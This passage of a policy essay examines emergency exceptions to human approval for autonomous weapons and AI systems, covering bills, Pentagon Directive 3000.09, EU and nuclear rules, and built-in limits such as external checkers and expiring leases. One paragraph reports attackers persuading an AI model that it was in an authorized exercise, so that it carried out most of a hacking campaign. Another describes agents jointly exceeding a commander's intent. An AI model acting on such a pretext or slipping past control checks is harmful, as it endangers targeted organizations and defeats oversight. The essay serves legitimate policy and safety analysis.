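Under the HALO Act, then, a machine whose authority runs out in the middle of an attack must stop and request human approval. That is a sensible default for a drone hunting vehicles, but if the act applied to the battery, the eleventh minute of a raid would be the worst time to wait for two people to confer.

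The act is also far from a strict rule of approval, because it has a commander named for a whole class of engagements. Someone would have to answer for each death, even if no one had chosen the person who died. That answers part of the accountability argument but not the moral argument.

### Exemptions for defence

The House bill exempts missile defence, and the other bill, the HALO Act, exempts certain defensive systems, cyber capabilities, mines and other categories. Whether these exemptions undermine the principle depends on the reasons for them.

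Exempting missile defence from human approval fits the principle well if the reason is that nobody is aboard a missile, because a machine that shoots one down has not decided to kill anyone. Even its mistakes may be tolerable. When a laser hit the border agency's drone near El Paso, the agency lost only a drone. If lawmakers instead exempt missile defence because it is urgent, they accept the argument for acting before a human approves. The same reasoning would let a gun that guards the edge of a base fire at people without approval, since infantry can also attack without warning and the gun is as defensive as one that guards a ship.

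However, the better reason supports a narrower exemption than one for "missile defence systems". Aegis can engage aircraft as well as missiles, so exempting the whole system might let it fire on a plane with people inside without human approval. Lawmakers could avoid this by exempting engagements with uncrewed targets, whichever system carries them out. The Red Cross's limits on area and situation would still be useful, because a system could misclassify a crewed target as uncrewed.

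The exemption for mines is the hardest to defend. A mine that explodes under whoever steps on it, soldier or child, kills without a person's approval. If the HALO Act's exemption covers such mines, it allows one of the crudest forms of killing without human approval, which the Act's sponsor objects to.

### Nuclear weapons

The HALO Act would also forbid using AI to remove a human from decisions critical to the president's choices about nuclear weapons. Just Security finds broad agreement on a ban on AI-enabled nuclear launch among the Senate's 2026 proposals, including the AI Guardrails Act. The Senate's annual defence bill also contains such a ban.

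The case for allowing no exception is stronger for nuclear weapons than for any other weapon, because the usual ways of bounding an emergency authority fail. Even a ten-minute limit leaves enough time for a launch. Nobody can recall a ballistic missile after launch, so the power to interrupt doesn't help, and a later review can't undo the deaths. Acting fast also gains less than it does for a warship, which loses the chance to shoot down an incoming missile if it waits too long. Nuclear retaliation doesn't stop the warheads already on their way, and a country whose submarines would survive the attack can still retaliate hours later. A launch on a false alarm would start the war that the weapons were meant to deter.

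A government that expects to lose its leaders in a first strike might still want retaliation to be automatic. It could get much of the same deterrent effect by authorizing other officers to decide whether to retaliate if the leaders die. Delegating that authority has its own dangers, but a person would still have to approve any launch after a warning.

The HALO Act covers decisions to stop using nuclear weapons as well as decisions to start, so a machine could make neither. It also covers actions critical to "informing" the president. This is wise, because a president with a few minutes to act on a machine's warning might have little choice but to believe it, even if automatic launch were banned.

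### Whether the rule would survive a crisis

The main objection to requiring human approval without exception is that people will break the rule in a crisis. A commander whose position is about to fall will not want armed drones to sit idle because the enemy has jammed the link to their operators. If the law allows no exceptions, nobody will have decided beforehand what the drones may attack, for how long, or who must examine the result. The commander might then use them without limits, which would be worse than a narrow exception.

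In some of these crises, a person can approve a target before the link fails. Mother Jones reports that on many drones in Ukraine, AI takes control for the last 500 metres of the approach, which takes 18 seconds at 100 kilometres an hour. A person has already picked the target, and the software only finishes the attack.

The chairman of the UN expert group drew a related distinction in September. According to the UN transcript, a "specific group of targets" means one that the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined, such as a particular formation, which is different from telling a machine to find tanks and choose among them. Approval in advance therefore answers part of the argument from jamming, but if the people under attack surrender in those last 18 seconds, nobody may be able to call the drone off.

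Defenders of the rule can also reply that breaking it differs from using an exception. An officer who breaks the rule has to justify it afterwards, and a court may be lenient if the danger was real, whereas an exception gives the officer legal authority from the start, and others will claim it in weaker cases. This reply works better for soldiers than for machines. A soldier can break a rule on the spot, but a drone can attack people without approval only if engineers gave it that ability earlier. A state that intends to keep the rule should leave the ability out, because including it prepares for an exception without setting any limits on it.

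On the states that refuse to sign, Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch told Common Dreams that major military powers "eventually abide by" new norms they had objected to, citing other countries' bans on landmines and cluster munitions. States negotiated both bans outside the consensus talks in Geneva, and they could do the same for autonomous weapons. They may still have time to act before using such weapons against people becomes established practice. Al-Monitor (2026) reported in August that experts knew of no confirmed case of a fully autonomous weapon directly targeting humans.

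Coyle's precedent is encouraging, but inspectors would have much more trouble checking whether a drone waits for human approval than counting mines in a warehouse. A drone like the Altius might need only a changed setting to stop waiting. An army that suspected its enemy of changing the setting would be under pressure to change its own.

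## The case for legal exceptions with an end date and a report

Some lawyers and legislators accept that officials will have to set rules aside in an emergency, but want the law to fix the terms beforehand so that nobody has to invent them under attack. Their main safeguard is an end date, because the person best placed to end an emergency power is often the person using it. They also want a report, because legislators and courts can't object to an exception they don't know about.

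### Three theories of emergency power

In a crisis, the Senate of the Roman Republic could advise a consul to name a dictator, who held sweeping powers for at most six months. The consul normally named somebody else, so the man who declared the emergency did not gain power from it. This worked for about three centuries before the office fell out of use. Sulla revived it in 82 BC without a time limit, and Julius Caesar took it for life in 44 BC. Each had an army loyal to him personally, and a six-month limit was no protection against that.

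Bruce Ackerman, a constitutional lawyer at Yale, was more worried about legislatures that renew emergency powers out of habit. In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), he proposed that a president should be able to act alone only until the legislature could vote, which would be a brief period. A simple majority could then extend the emergency for two months. The next two months would need 60% of the votes, the two after that 70%, and every later extension 80%. From about the seventh month, little more than a fifth of the legislators could end the emergency, which is a lot of power to give a small minority during a long war. The scheme assumes that a danger grave enough to justify the powers would persuade most of the opposition too.

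Legislators can't vote on a ten-minute permission to fire, but each renewal could require approval from someone of higher rank. At the power station, the duty officer might renew the battery's authority to fire once, the base commander a second time, and only somebody at headquarters a third time. By then the raid would have lasted half an hour, which is long enough to reach headquarters by telephone.

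Oren Gross, another American law professor, distrusts exceptions written into the law, because officials get used to them and start applying them in ordinary times. In *Chaos and Rules* (2003), he argued that officials facing a catastrophe may break the law if they see no other way, but must openly admit what they did. The public then decides whether to approve, for instance through a retrospective law, or to punish them. Since the officials can't know which it will be, they have a strong reason to break the law only when the danger is real.

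For weapons, Gross's scheme depends on disclosures that the public may never get. When DefenseScoop (2023) asked the Pentagon about its reviews of autonomous weapons, a spokesperson declined to discuss any particular system. A legal duty to report would at least apply whether or not officials wanted to disclose anything.

### Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, normally requires three of the department's top officials to review and approve an autonomous weapon twice, before formal development and again before fielding. In the second review, they verify, among other things, that testers have tried the weapon under realistic conditions, that lawyers have reviewed it, that operators have clear procedures for switching it off, and that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it does something unintended.

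Weapons for local defence are exempt from these reviews if a person supervises them and can stop them, and if their targets are "materiel", which means equipment rather than people. They must also be intercepting an attack that is time-critical or large enough to saturate the defences, and protecting a base, ship or vehicle with people on it. (A separate clause covers supervised weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles and vessels on operations.) If the power station were on a military base, the battery would probably qualify once somebody was assigned to supervise it.

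This exemption is permanent, and nobody has to declare an emergency to use it. It is limited by scope instead. A commander who wanted to use the same weapon against trucks outside the perimeter would need specific approval. The weapon must still go through testing and legal review, and officials are supposed to record why it qualifies. But the word "materiel" includes crewed aircraft, so the exemption leaves the same gap as the Red Cross's ban on targeting people.

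Semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets or groups of targets that an operator has selected, need no senior review either. Whether a weapon needs review can therefore depend on what counts as a "specific target group", which is ambiguous. A swarm chasing scattered tanks is semi-autonomous and needs no senior review if it is still attacking the group its operator chose, but it needs two such reviews if it is now finding tanks for itself.

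The directive's waiver for urgent military need is one sentence long. Any of the four senior officials who carry out the senior reviews may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive those reviews. The directive sets no end date for the waiver, does not define urgency, has no rule on renewal, and does not require the department to tell anyone outside it.

The waiver removes the senior reviews but not the separate duties to test the weapon, have lawyers examine it, and design it so that people can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". However, the department's leaders use the senior reviews to verify that these duties have been fulfilled. After a waiver, the duties rest mainly with the armed service that wants the weapon, and three fewer people have to sign that it has fulfilled them.

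The directive's most useful limit for an emergency applies to every weapon it covers, including those that are exempt or have a waiver. A weapon must complete its engagements within a timeframe and area consistent with what its commander and operator intend. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get more input from an operator before continuing. If an enemy has jammed the link, the operator can't provide that input, so the weapon must stop. Within its limits, the weapon may still act without a link.

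However, the commander's intentions set those limits, and the directive sets no maximum. A commander could, for example, set a timeframe of a week for a drone to hunt over a city. The duty is also a standard for design and testing. Tests must provide "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will stop when it should, but they can't guarantee that it will.

Approvals under the directive can lapse even without an end date. If a weapon's algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially, the old approval no longer covers it and the reviews start again. This rule could be stricter than an annual deadline for a weapon whose engineers rewrite its software every month. But somebody has to decide whether a change is substantial, and during a war the people deciding may not want a new review.

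### The overdue update

The White House memorandum NSPM-11, dated June 5, 2026, gave the department 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. The deadline was September 3, but as of December 5 the department does not appear to have published an update. It may have issued one privately, since it approved its new targeting doctrine in April without disclosing it publicly, according to NDTV. If it has not issued an update, the 2023 text still applies.

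Just Security argued in July, while the update was pending, that the directive's definitions needed updating rather than an overhaul. A short addition would also fix the waiver by setting a maximum term, a rule for renewal and a named recipient for the report. The directive itself is valid for only a limited period (Human Rights Watch, 2023), but a waiver under it has no such limit. It is unclear what would happen to an old waiver if the department replaced the rule it waives.

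NSPM-11 sets much tighter limits on exceptions to a rule about suppliers. Security agencies must, as far as the law allows, terminate contracts with companies that have repeatedly acted against the memorandum's AI policy. An agency may make an exception where national security requires, but only for a defined period of no more than a year. The head of the agency must personally report each exception in writing to two of the president's assistants within 30 days. By contrast, the Pentagon needs neither an end date nor a report to field an autonomous weapon that has skipped its senior reviews.

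### The AI Guardrails Act

The *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* (2026), a U.S. Senate bill from Democrat Elissa Slotkin, would add both an end date and a report. It would forbid the Department of Defense to use AI to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, to monitor or target people in the United States without an individual legal basis, or to apply lethal force through autonomous weapons without appropriate human judgment and supervision. Only the last of these bans could be waived, so the nuclear ban would hold even in an emergency.

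The secretary of defense would have to sign each waiver in person and certify that extraordinary circumstances required it. Each waiver would cover one system and last no more than a year. Congress would receive notice within five days of a waiver for development or fielding, and again if the system changed substantially. The notice would have to describe where and for how long the department meant to use the weapon, how operators could deactivate it, and how the department would monitor it. The notice would have to be unclassified but could include a classified annex.

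The secretary could renew the waiver for up to a year at a time, and the bill does not cap the number of renewals. Ackerman's scheme makes each renewal harder than the last, but under the bill every renewal would be equally easy, and the secretary would decide each one. Since the Supreme Court's 1983 decision in *INS v. Chadha*, Congress would normally have to pass a law to cancel a waiver, and the president could veto it. The notice would still help, because Congress controls the weapon's funding and can call the secretary to testify.

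The bill's most original condition is that the secretary must certify that the system is no more likely to produce a result contrary to the commander's intent than trained human operators doing an equivalent job in equivalent conditions. Testing that takes time. Suppose operators get one decision in 100 wrong. A machine with the same true error rate would complete *n* independent trials without a mistake with probability 0.99 to the power of *n*, which falls below 5% at about 300 trials. So testers would need roughly 300 flawless trials to be 95% confident that the machine errs no more often than people do. A single mistake would raise the number to more than 470. The bill does not set a level of confidence, so a secretary in a hurry might accept far fewer trials.

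There is also unlikely to be a good record of human errors in the conditions that matter. Nobody can know how often officers misjudge a mass drone raid on a power station before the first one happens. The test doesn't account for how serious the errors are, which was Scharre's objection to comparing error rates. And because the commander's intent is the standard, a machine that accurately carries out a reckless plan would pass.

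The bill's waiver goes further than the directive's in one respect. Under the directive, the deputy secretary can waive the senior reviews, but the duty to allow for appropriate human judgement remains. The bill would write that duty into law and let the secretary waive it. The directive would still impose the duty inside the department, but the department can rewrite the directive.

The bill does guard against a looser rewrite of the directive. It would require other uses of AI in autonomous weapons to comply with the version "dated January 25, 2023", which would still bind the department even if the overdue update were less strict. The drawback is that a better update would not automatically replace that version either.

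### The Senate's defence bill

Congress is more likely to act through the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that sets defence policy. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft for 2027 on June 10, 2026. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the committee mostly followed a bill by Democrats Jack Reed and Chris Coons rather than Slotkin's. The draft would write the directive's review process into law, so the department could no longer abolish it with a new directive. The draft's ban on AI-enabled nuclear launch also covers other autonomous technology.

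For other weapons, the draft bans lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment", according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). The directive has never clearly defined "appropriate", and the draft includes requirements meant to make the word more specific. Weapons would have to allow for human supervision, include a way to intervene or end the use of force, have fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, and keep records of how they selected their targets. The department would also have to keep a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The repository would be more useful to a later reviewer than a notice of a waiver, because it would show what the machines did.

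S. 4682, a separate Senate bill published on GovInfo, heavily qualifies similar duties. It requires supervision and a means of ending the use of force only "to the maximum extent practicable" and "when appropriate given system design". A manufacturer could build a drone that no one can contact after launch and argue that a stop button would not be appropriate to its design. If the final defence act used the same words, the duty would be weakest for such weapons, which need it most.

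Enforcement could also be weak. The draft gives the Pentagon's operational testing office the job of ensuring that these weapons work as expected against a real enemy, but the department's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

It is uncertain whether the draft will become law. On July 14, the Senate voted 50 to 46 to end debate on whether to take up the bill, but the motion needed 60 votes, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). The Senate had not returned to the bill by November 17, when Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) appeared. The House passed its own version on July 22 by 216 votes to 212, and committee staff have been negotiating a compromise. Senator Tim Kaine expects the bill to "get resolved at the same time" as defence spending, according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*. Temporary funding for the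 Pentagon runs out on December 11.

If Congress passes nothing by January 3, 2027, both versions expire. That might only delay the rules on autonomous weapons, because Democrats won both chambers in November and Reed is in line to chair the Senate committee. The administration also has a reason to want a bill this year, because the Senate version would authorize a command for robotic and autonomous systems similar to the one Hegseth is setting up. Vincent reports that Hegseth's team plans to confer with Congress by December 31 about that command's powers.

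### Counter-drone approvals and the Homeland Security waiver

Hegseth's counter-drone memorandum shows that a policy can mention time limits without requiring them. The early approvals it allows may be "interim, conditional, or time-bound", according to the release reprinted by The St. Kitts Nevis Observer. The "or" means that an approval can be interim without having an end date. The release gives no maximum term or renewal rule for these approvals, and the firm deadlines apply to the officials who might refuse them.

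A temporary approval might also outlast its original purpose. Officials must use relevant earlier approvals to speed up comparable decisions, and the armed services may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates a new risk. According to ExecutiveGov, the policy extends to clearances from other federal agencies. So one base's interim approval could help justify approval at the next before anyone has finished the full review. Sharing good test results is sensible and saves time, but later approvers may treat a provisional judgement as final.

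The November correction to the memo moved some of the legal work closer to the officials trying to act quickly. Vincent reports that completed legal reviews now go to the department's general counsel through the legal adviser of the counter-drone task force, rather than through a deputy general counsel. Hegseth wrote in the memo that "self-imposed restrictions" would not delay protection against drones, but many of the limits on autonomous weapons, including Directive 3000.09, are self-imposed.

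The Department of Homeland Security's revised AI directive gives its chief AI officer a still broader power. The officer may waive any requirement, "including prohibited uses of AI", according to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*, but must coordinate with other officials and document the technical and operational reasons. A waiver can't override law, regulation or government-wide policy. But it could lift the department's requirement of human oversight for high-impact AI, a category that includes some uses in critical infrastructure. It could also lift the department's ban on relying solely on AI for arrests and searches, where no outside rule forbids the same thing.

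MeriTalk mentions no requirement for an emergency before the officer can use this power, and no end date for waivers. That makes it a general power to make exceptions, which the officer could use with or without an emergency.

### Civilian AI, reactors and power grids

Article 46 of the EU's AI Act lets a national market surveillance authority allow a high-risk AI system into service before its conformity assessment is complete, for exceptional reasons such as public security or the protection of human life or key infrastructure. The act normally requires this assessment, which checks that the system meets the law's standards, before anyone sells the system or puts it into service. The early permission lasts for a limited period while the assessment continues, but the article sets no number of days. A program that decides which districts to disconnect from a failing grid would probably count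 as high-risk. The act does not cover systems that are exclusively for military use.

The authority must first conclude that the system meets the act's substantive requirements. For most AI in critical infrastructure, the manufacturer ordinarily carries out the assessment itself, so the exception can involve more outside scrutiny than the normal route. The authority must also inform the European Commission and the other member states, which have 15 days to object. If the Commission finds the permission unjustified, the authority must withdraw it.

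In a more urgent case, police or civil protection authorities may use a system first and request permission during or after its use. If permission is refused, they must stop at once and discard everything the system produced. This resembles Gross's idea of acting first and answering for it afterwards, but adds a legal procedure and a fixed penalty. Discarding the results works well for a program that identifies faces, but it would not help a district that has already lost power. A grid company could not use this urgent route anyway.

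Under 10 CFR 50.54(x), which dates from 1983, an American nuclear plant may depart from its licence conditions in an emergency if the action is reasonable and immediately needed to protect the public, and if no permitted action that would give adequate protection is immediately apparent. At minimum, a licensed senior operator must approve the departure in advance, so control software could recommend it but not authorize it. If the plant departs from its technical specifications in this way, it must notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission within an hour.

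The rule has no fixed time limit because its conditions end the exception once the crew can see a permitted way to protect the public. These conditions suit an emergency of unknown length better than a set number of minutes would, provided the person deciding is competent and will have to explain the decision soon afterwards. They would suit a machine badly, because "reasonable" and "immediately apparent" are hard to turn into code.

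The Federal Power Act gives the US secretary of energy two emergency powers over the grid. Under one, section 202(c), the secretary may order companies to generate power, deliver it or connect their networks in wartime or when a shortage or another cause creates an emergency. An order that may conflict with environmental law expires after at most 90 days. The secretary may renew it any number of times, for up to 90 days each, and has repeatedly renewed such orders since 2025 to keep old power stations open. The section sets no fixed time limit for other orders.

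Section 215A covers cyberattacks, electromagnetic pulses, solar storms and physical attacks that threaten the most important parts of the grid. The president must first identify the emergency in writing and promptly notify Congress. The secretary may then order emergency measures for up to 15 days. The order can be renewed for up to 15 days at a time, but only if the president finds again in writing that the emergency continues or the measure is still necessary. Neither section mentions autonomous machines, but an order for emergency measures could plausibly require a utility to switch its automatic controls on or off.

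### The exceptions compared

The last column shows what happens when the person with the power to grant an exception says no.

| Exception | Trigger | Who decides | Time limit | Renewal | Report | If refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09, local defence | Weapon meant for time-critical or saturation attacks | Officials who classify the weapon | None | Not needed | Internal record | Weapon needs senior reviews |
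| Directive 3000.09, waiver | Urgent military need | Deputy secretary of defense | None | No rule | None required | Weapon needs senior reviews |
| AI Guardrails Act (bill) | Extraordinary circumstances and an error rate no worse than people's | Secretary of defense in person | 1 year | Up to 1 year each time, no cap | To Congress within 5 days | Ban on lethal force without appropriate judgment applies |
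| Counter-drone memo, interim approval | Low or manageable risk in tests | Approving office | Optional | No rule in the release | Refusals go to the task force | Refuser must explain in writing |
| Homeland Security waiver | No emergency needed | Chief AI officer | None mentioned | None mentioned | Documented reasons | Requirement applies |
| EU AI Act, Article 46 | Exceptional reasons, such as public security | National market surveillance authority | Limited period, no set number of days | No rule | To the Commission and member states | No early use; any urgent use stops and its results go |
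| 10 CFR 50.54(x) | Immediate need to protect the public, with no adequate permitted action apparent | Licensed senior operator | While the conditions hold | Not needed | To the regulator within 1 hour | Crew keeps to the licence |
| Section 202(c) | War, shortage or another grid emergency | Secretary of energy | 90 days if the order may conflict with environmental law | Up to 90 days each time, no cap | None required to issue an order | No order; ordinary rules apply |
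| Section 215A | President's written finding of a grid security emergency | Secretary of energy | 15 days | Up to 15 days each time, with a new presidential finding | President notifies Congress | Order lapses |

### Binding limits and paperwork

These limits are strongest when an official who wants to continue needs someone else's approval. Under section 215A, the secretary of energy can't continue unless the president signs again every 15 days, though this is a weak limit on a president who also wants to continue. A European police force that has used a system without permission must stop if the authority refuses it. But under the AI Guardrails Act, a secretary of defense who wanted to continue could sign again each year. The end date would force the secretary to reconsider and to make a new certification to Congress, but nobody else would have to agree.

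Some limits on exceptions work without an end date. No waiver under the Guardrails Act could cover a nuclear launch. The ban on delegation is a cruder limit. A secretary has limited time, so exceptions that need the secretary's own signature are unlikely to become routine for hundreds of systems.

The Homeland Security waiver mostly requires paperwork, since the officer who wants the exception can satisfy the condition by writing down the reasons for it. The Pentagon's experience with its guidelines on responsible AI suggests that such duties may be followed only in part. The department issued the guidelines in a 2021 memo, and the director of the Government Accountability Office's review told KJZZ that "it's not a department instruction". Most of the ten projects reviewed had taken at least initial steps to follow the guidelines, but four officials said that their project's requirements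 were not aligned with them. The office that helps teach the guidelines had filled three of its ten authorized posts.

Paperwork can still change what people do. Hegseth evidently thinks so, since his memo discourages refusals by making officials sign an explanation for each one. Similarly, if an officer had to sign a new explanation each time an interim approval continued, and send it to someone who did not want the equipment, fewer approvals would continue unnoticed.

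A report must also go to someone with the power to act on it. The call a nuclear plant makes within one hour matters because the regulator can fine the company or shut down the reactor. The deputy secretary's waiver requires no report outside the department, so Congress may never have the chance to question it. Requiring a report to Congress would cause almost no delay in an emergency, because the official could act first and report within five days.

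The fixed time limits in these exceptions are all at least 15 days. They restrict how long an official may use a power, but a battery can fire all its missiles in the first few minutes. The limit on that timescale is the directive's duty to end an engagement that has exceeded its permitted time or area, and by then the machine may be the only thing able to end it.

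## The case for limits built into the machine

If nobody can reach a machine in time to end its attack, someone has to design it beforehand to stop on its own. People who favour built-in limits accept laws, orders and supervision, but they argue that a written limit has no effect at machine speed unless some mechanism enforces it.

In a 2026 article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher on autonomous systems, argues for building limits into the machine. Directive 3000.09 requires designers to allow for appropriate levels of human judgement, but nothing built into a weapon ensures that anyone exercises it before the weapon acts. The commander has to answer for a decision that nobody made if a supervised machine finishes an action before its operator can react.

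Software engineers have a similar complaint about AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on someone's behalf. Bucci, Caballero and Karp, in *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems*, call a permission "advisory" if nothing enforces it at the moment of action. Many systems check a permission once, when a session begins, and then assume it still holds. This did less harm when people did the work, because people usually stop when told the job is over. Fernandez (2026), in *Operationalizing Reconstructive Authority*, likewise argues that agents fail by carrying out decisions they no longer have authority for, and that they should establish their authority from current conditions each time they act.

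The same thing could happen at the power station. Suppose the raid ends after four minutes and the engineers send up their inspection drone after six. The battery's ten-minute permission is still valid, even though the raid that justified it is over. The time limit restricts how long an outdated permission can do harm, but Bucci and colleagues argue that a permission should end as soon as it is no longer justified.

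### A permission check outside the AI model

Oktenli would have a mechanism outside the AI model authorize each action. On the battery, the model would pick a target and propose a shot. A small separate program, or a chip wired into the firing circuit, would check the time, the target's distance and the number of missiles already fired, and would complete the circuit only if all three were within set limits. The model could not change the checker's settings.

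The checker should be separate from the AI model because people can talk a model out of its restraint. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that state-linked attackers had convinced its model that it was taking part in an authorized defensive exercise. The model then did most of the work in a campaign against roughly 30 organizations. This tactic would not work on a checker that only compares three numbers. The Pentagon's written rule, Directive 3000.09, does not apply to autonomous cyber capabilities, so it does not cover the Pentagon's own cyber agents.

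Each permission must also apply to only one specific action. Bucci and colleagues describe a system that signed the permission and the request as separate documents, which let an attacker attach a different request to a valid permission. Engineers fixed this by making one signature cover both. Similarly, the battery's permission to shoot at one drone must not carry over to another aircraft that crosses its path.

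*Computation Is Not Authority* (Das, 2026) proposes checking each action twice. A protected part of the system examines the proposed action and issues a permission tied to it, normally valid for one use. A separate component then verifies that permission at the point where the action would take effect, such as the firing circuit. If a check times out or the network fails, the action does not go ahead. Das, an independent inventor, has published the design as an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone may submit to the main internet standards body, so it does not carry that body's endorsement.

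A separate checker is only as independent as its information. If it relies on the model to label a target "hostile drone", it can't catch an error in that label. It can measure time, distance and the number of shots for itself, but to tell whether an aircraft has people aboard, it would need its own sensors and probably its own AI. External checks therefore enforce limits on time, place and amount much better than limits on the type of target.

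Checking each action alone can also miss harm that builds up over several steps. Oktenli gives the example of an agent that moves, scans and opens things, where each action looks innocuous. According to NDTV, the Pentagon is building "an interoperable network of AI agents" to support commanders. In such a network, one agent might find a vehicle, another identify it and a third propose a drone to attack it. Each could stay within its own permissions while the result went beyond what any commander meant to allow. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* discusses treating the whole chain from detection to strike as a weapon system. A check at the end of the chain would then have to examine how the target reached that point.

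### Permission that lapses unless renewed

An order to stop works only if the machine receives it. Engineers can avoid depending on such an order by making the machine's permission to act lapse unless somebody keeps renewing it, so that the machine stops when no renewal arrives. Railways have long used a simple version, the dead man's handle, which puts on the brakes if the driver lets go.

*Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) showed how to make permissions expire safely over an unreliable network. Several computers keep copies of a file, and nobody should change the original while another computer is relying on an old copy. The server therefore grants each computer a "lease", a right that lasts for a fixed time, and asks every leaseholder for consent before it changes the file. If one of them has crashed or lost its connection, the server waits until the lease runs out. By then the lost computer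 has stopped using the old copy, so the server can change the file without hearing from it. A commander who loses contact with a weapons battery would want the same assurance that it has stopped acting on its old authority.

Gray and Cheriton had to weigh the extra traffic from frequent renewals against the delay that a long lease causes when a computer becomes unreachable. For the file system they studied, a ten-second lease cut the checking traffic to a tenth of what it would be without leases, and longer leases reduced it little further. A poor choice of lease length has more serious consequences for a weapon. If the lease is too short, a brief radio fault disarms the weapon in the middle of a raid, and if it is too long, the weapon keeps firing after its commander wants it to stop.

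The following figures are illustrative. A control post renews the battery's lease every five seconds. The battery should keep working through a 20-second radio outage, and its commander can tolerate at most 60 seconds of unwanted action. A missile takes up to 15 seconds to reach its target, and the battery's clock may be wrong by one second.

If the lease is renewed every five seconds, it must last at least 25 seconds to cover a 20-second radio outage. At worst, the radio fails just before a renewal is due, when the last renewal is already almost five seconds old.

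The longest acceptable lease depends on how long unwanted action may continue after the commander decides to stop, here 60 seconds. In the worst case, the commander decides just after a renewal and the radio fails at the same moment, so the battery has the whole lease left. Its clock may run a second slow, and a missile launched at the last instant may fly for another 15 seconds. The lease can therefore last at most 60 − 15 − 1 = 44 seconds.

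So a lease of between 25 and 44 seconds meets both requirements, although 26 is a safer minimum because the clock might also run a second fast. As Gray and Cheriton explain, a leaseholder with a slow clock is the dangerous case because it keeps using a right that has expired by the issuer's clock. A fast clock only ends the lease early, which adds a few messages in a file system but might leave a drone unopposed in a raid.

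One second is a generous allowance, because an ordinary quartz clock drifts by no more than a few seconds a day. A clock set by satellite is a bigger risk, because an enemy can fake the signals. The control post can avoid this by sending the lease as a duration, which the battery counts down on its own clock. Each renewal also needs a signature, and a number that the battery accepts only once so that an enemy can't record a renewal and play it back.

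If the enemy can jam the radio for five minutes, no lease length works, because the lease would have to last at least 305 seconds to survive the outage and at most 44 seconds to limit the unwanted action. Renewing it every second instead of every five seconds would lower the minimum only to 301 seconds.

The commander has to change what the lease covers. The 60-second limit reflects a judgement about how much harm unwanted firing could do, so it can be longer for an authority that could do less harm. Permission to fire at any drone within three kilometres might lapse after 44 seconds, while permission to fire at something diving on the station at 300 kilometres an hour might last through the outage. That would require the commander to accept up to 321 seconds of unwanted action under the narrower permission. Permission to watch and track could last for hours.

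Automatic renewal would defeat the lease's purpose, because a computer at the control post that sends a renewal every five seconds, whether or not anyone is there, shows only that the radio works. Nobody will press a button that often for long, but an officer could hold down a switch that allows the computer to send renewals. On the Aegis ship, the officer had to turn the key back to end the system's authority. With a held switch, it would also end if the officer collapsed.

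Stopping when contact is lost is also the wrong default for some machines. The relay at the substation must keep working when it loses contact with the control room, because the storm that cut the communications line may be about to cause the fault the relay protects against. Stopping partway through an action can also be dangerous. Bucci and colleagues accept that continuing can be right in emergencies and safety-critical systems, where stopping may do more harm, but they want designers to choose that default openly and justify it.

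### Bombers that turned back

In the 1950s, the US Air Force made turning back the default for its nuclear bombers. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From Chief of Staff, USAF, to the JCS* reproduces a secret 1958 memo on the procedure, called "Fail Safe". On warning of an attack, the bombers would take off and fly towards their targets. At a set point on the route, each crew would turn for home unless it had received the "go" word. According to Time's *The Safety Catch On the Deterrent*, the point differed from mission to mission, and a crew that received an order to go on still had to check it.

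The limit made the Air Force more willing to act. Its chief of staff had complained that warning was poor, decisions were slow and nobody had authority to launch the bombers. Because the crews would turn back by default, he felt able to tell the bomber command to launch the bombers automatically in a defence emergency. He would not have launched missiles on the same evidence, since nobody could turn them back if the alarm proved false. For those who want machines to act first, this is probably the best argument for built-in limits, because a commander can safely grant more authority if it ends by itself.

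In tests, the "go" word reached 95% of the aircraft, so with this default about one bomber in 20 might have gone home in a real war when its commanders wanted it to attack. The chief of staff accepted that and expected better radios to fix most of the problem. His claim that the launch would be "without the slightest risk" if the alarm was false was less convincing, because Soviet officers watching bombers approach could not have known that the crews meant to turn round.

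The crews' discipline enforced this limit, since nothing in the aircraft did. In notes to a set of Air Force films, Burr (2010) quotes a former B-52 pilot, Don Clawson, who wrote that the bomber had no electronic interlock to prevent its crew from arming and dropping the weapons, and who was amazed in hindsight at the "total reliance" on the crew's integrity. Fail Safe therefore supports the idea of a permission that lapses, but it also shows that a written rule worked for years without a mechanism to enforce it. The rule could work because each aircraft carried several trained people who understood what a mistake would mean. A drone has no crew aboard, so its designers would have to build in a mechanism to enforce the limit.

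### Limits on area, target type and number of actions

A lease has the same weakness as any other time limit, because the battery could fire all its missiles in the first 20 seconds.

The simplest way to limit the number of shots is to load fewer missiles. If the crew loads six, no software fault or attacker can make the battery fire a seventh. A counter in the external checker is more flexible because an officer can raise the limit during a long raid, but an attacker might be able to raise it too. In either case, the commander has to guess the size of the raid, and if the guess is too low, the battery may have to stop firing while drones are still arriving.

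A machine whose rate of actions is limited still needs a limit on their total number. Microsoft's *Agent Hypervisor Execution Control* (2026), a draft specification for controlling AI agents, requires a high privilege level for actions that nobody can undo. If an agent receives that level temporarily, the permission expires after five minutes by default and an hour at most. The default rate limit at that level is 50 requests a second, with bursts of up to 100, so an agent could make 100 + 50 × 300 = 15,100 requests in five minutes. That may be reasonable for a program that updates records, but it shows that a fast machine can do a great deal even with an expiry and a rate limit.

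The same specification defines a quarantine for misbehaving agents, with a start time, an expiry and a reason, but Microsoft notes that its reference software does not enforce the quarantine at runtime. An agent can therefore keep working while the software records it as quarantined.

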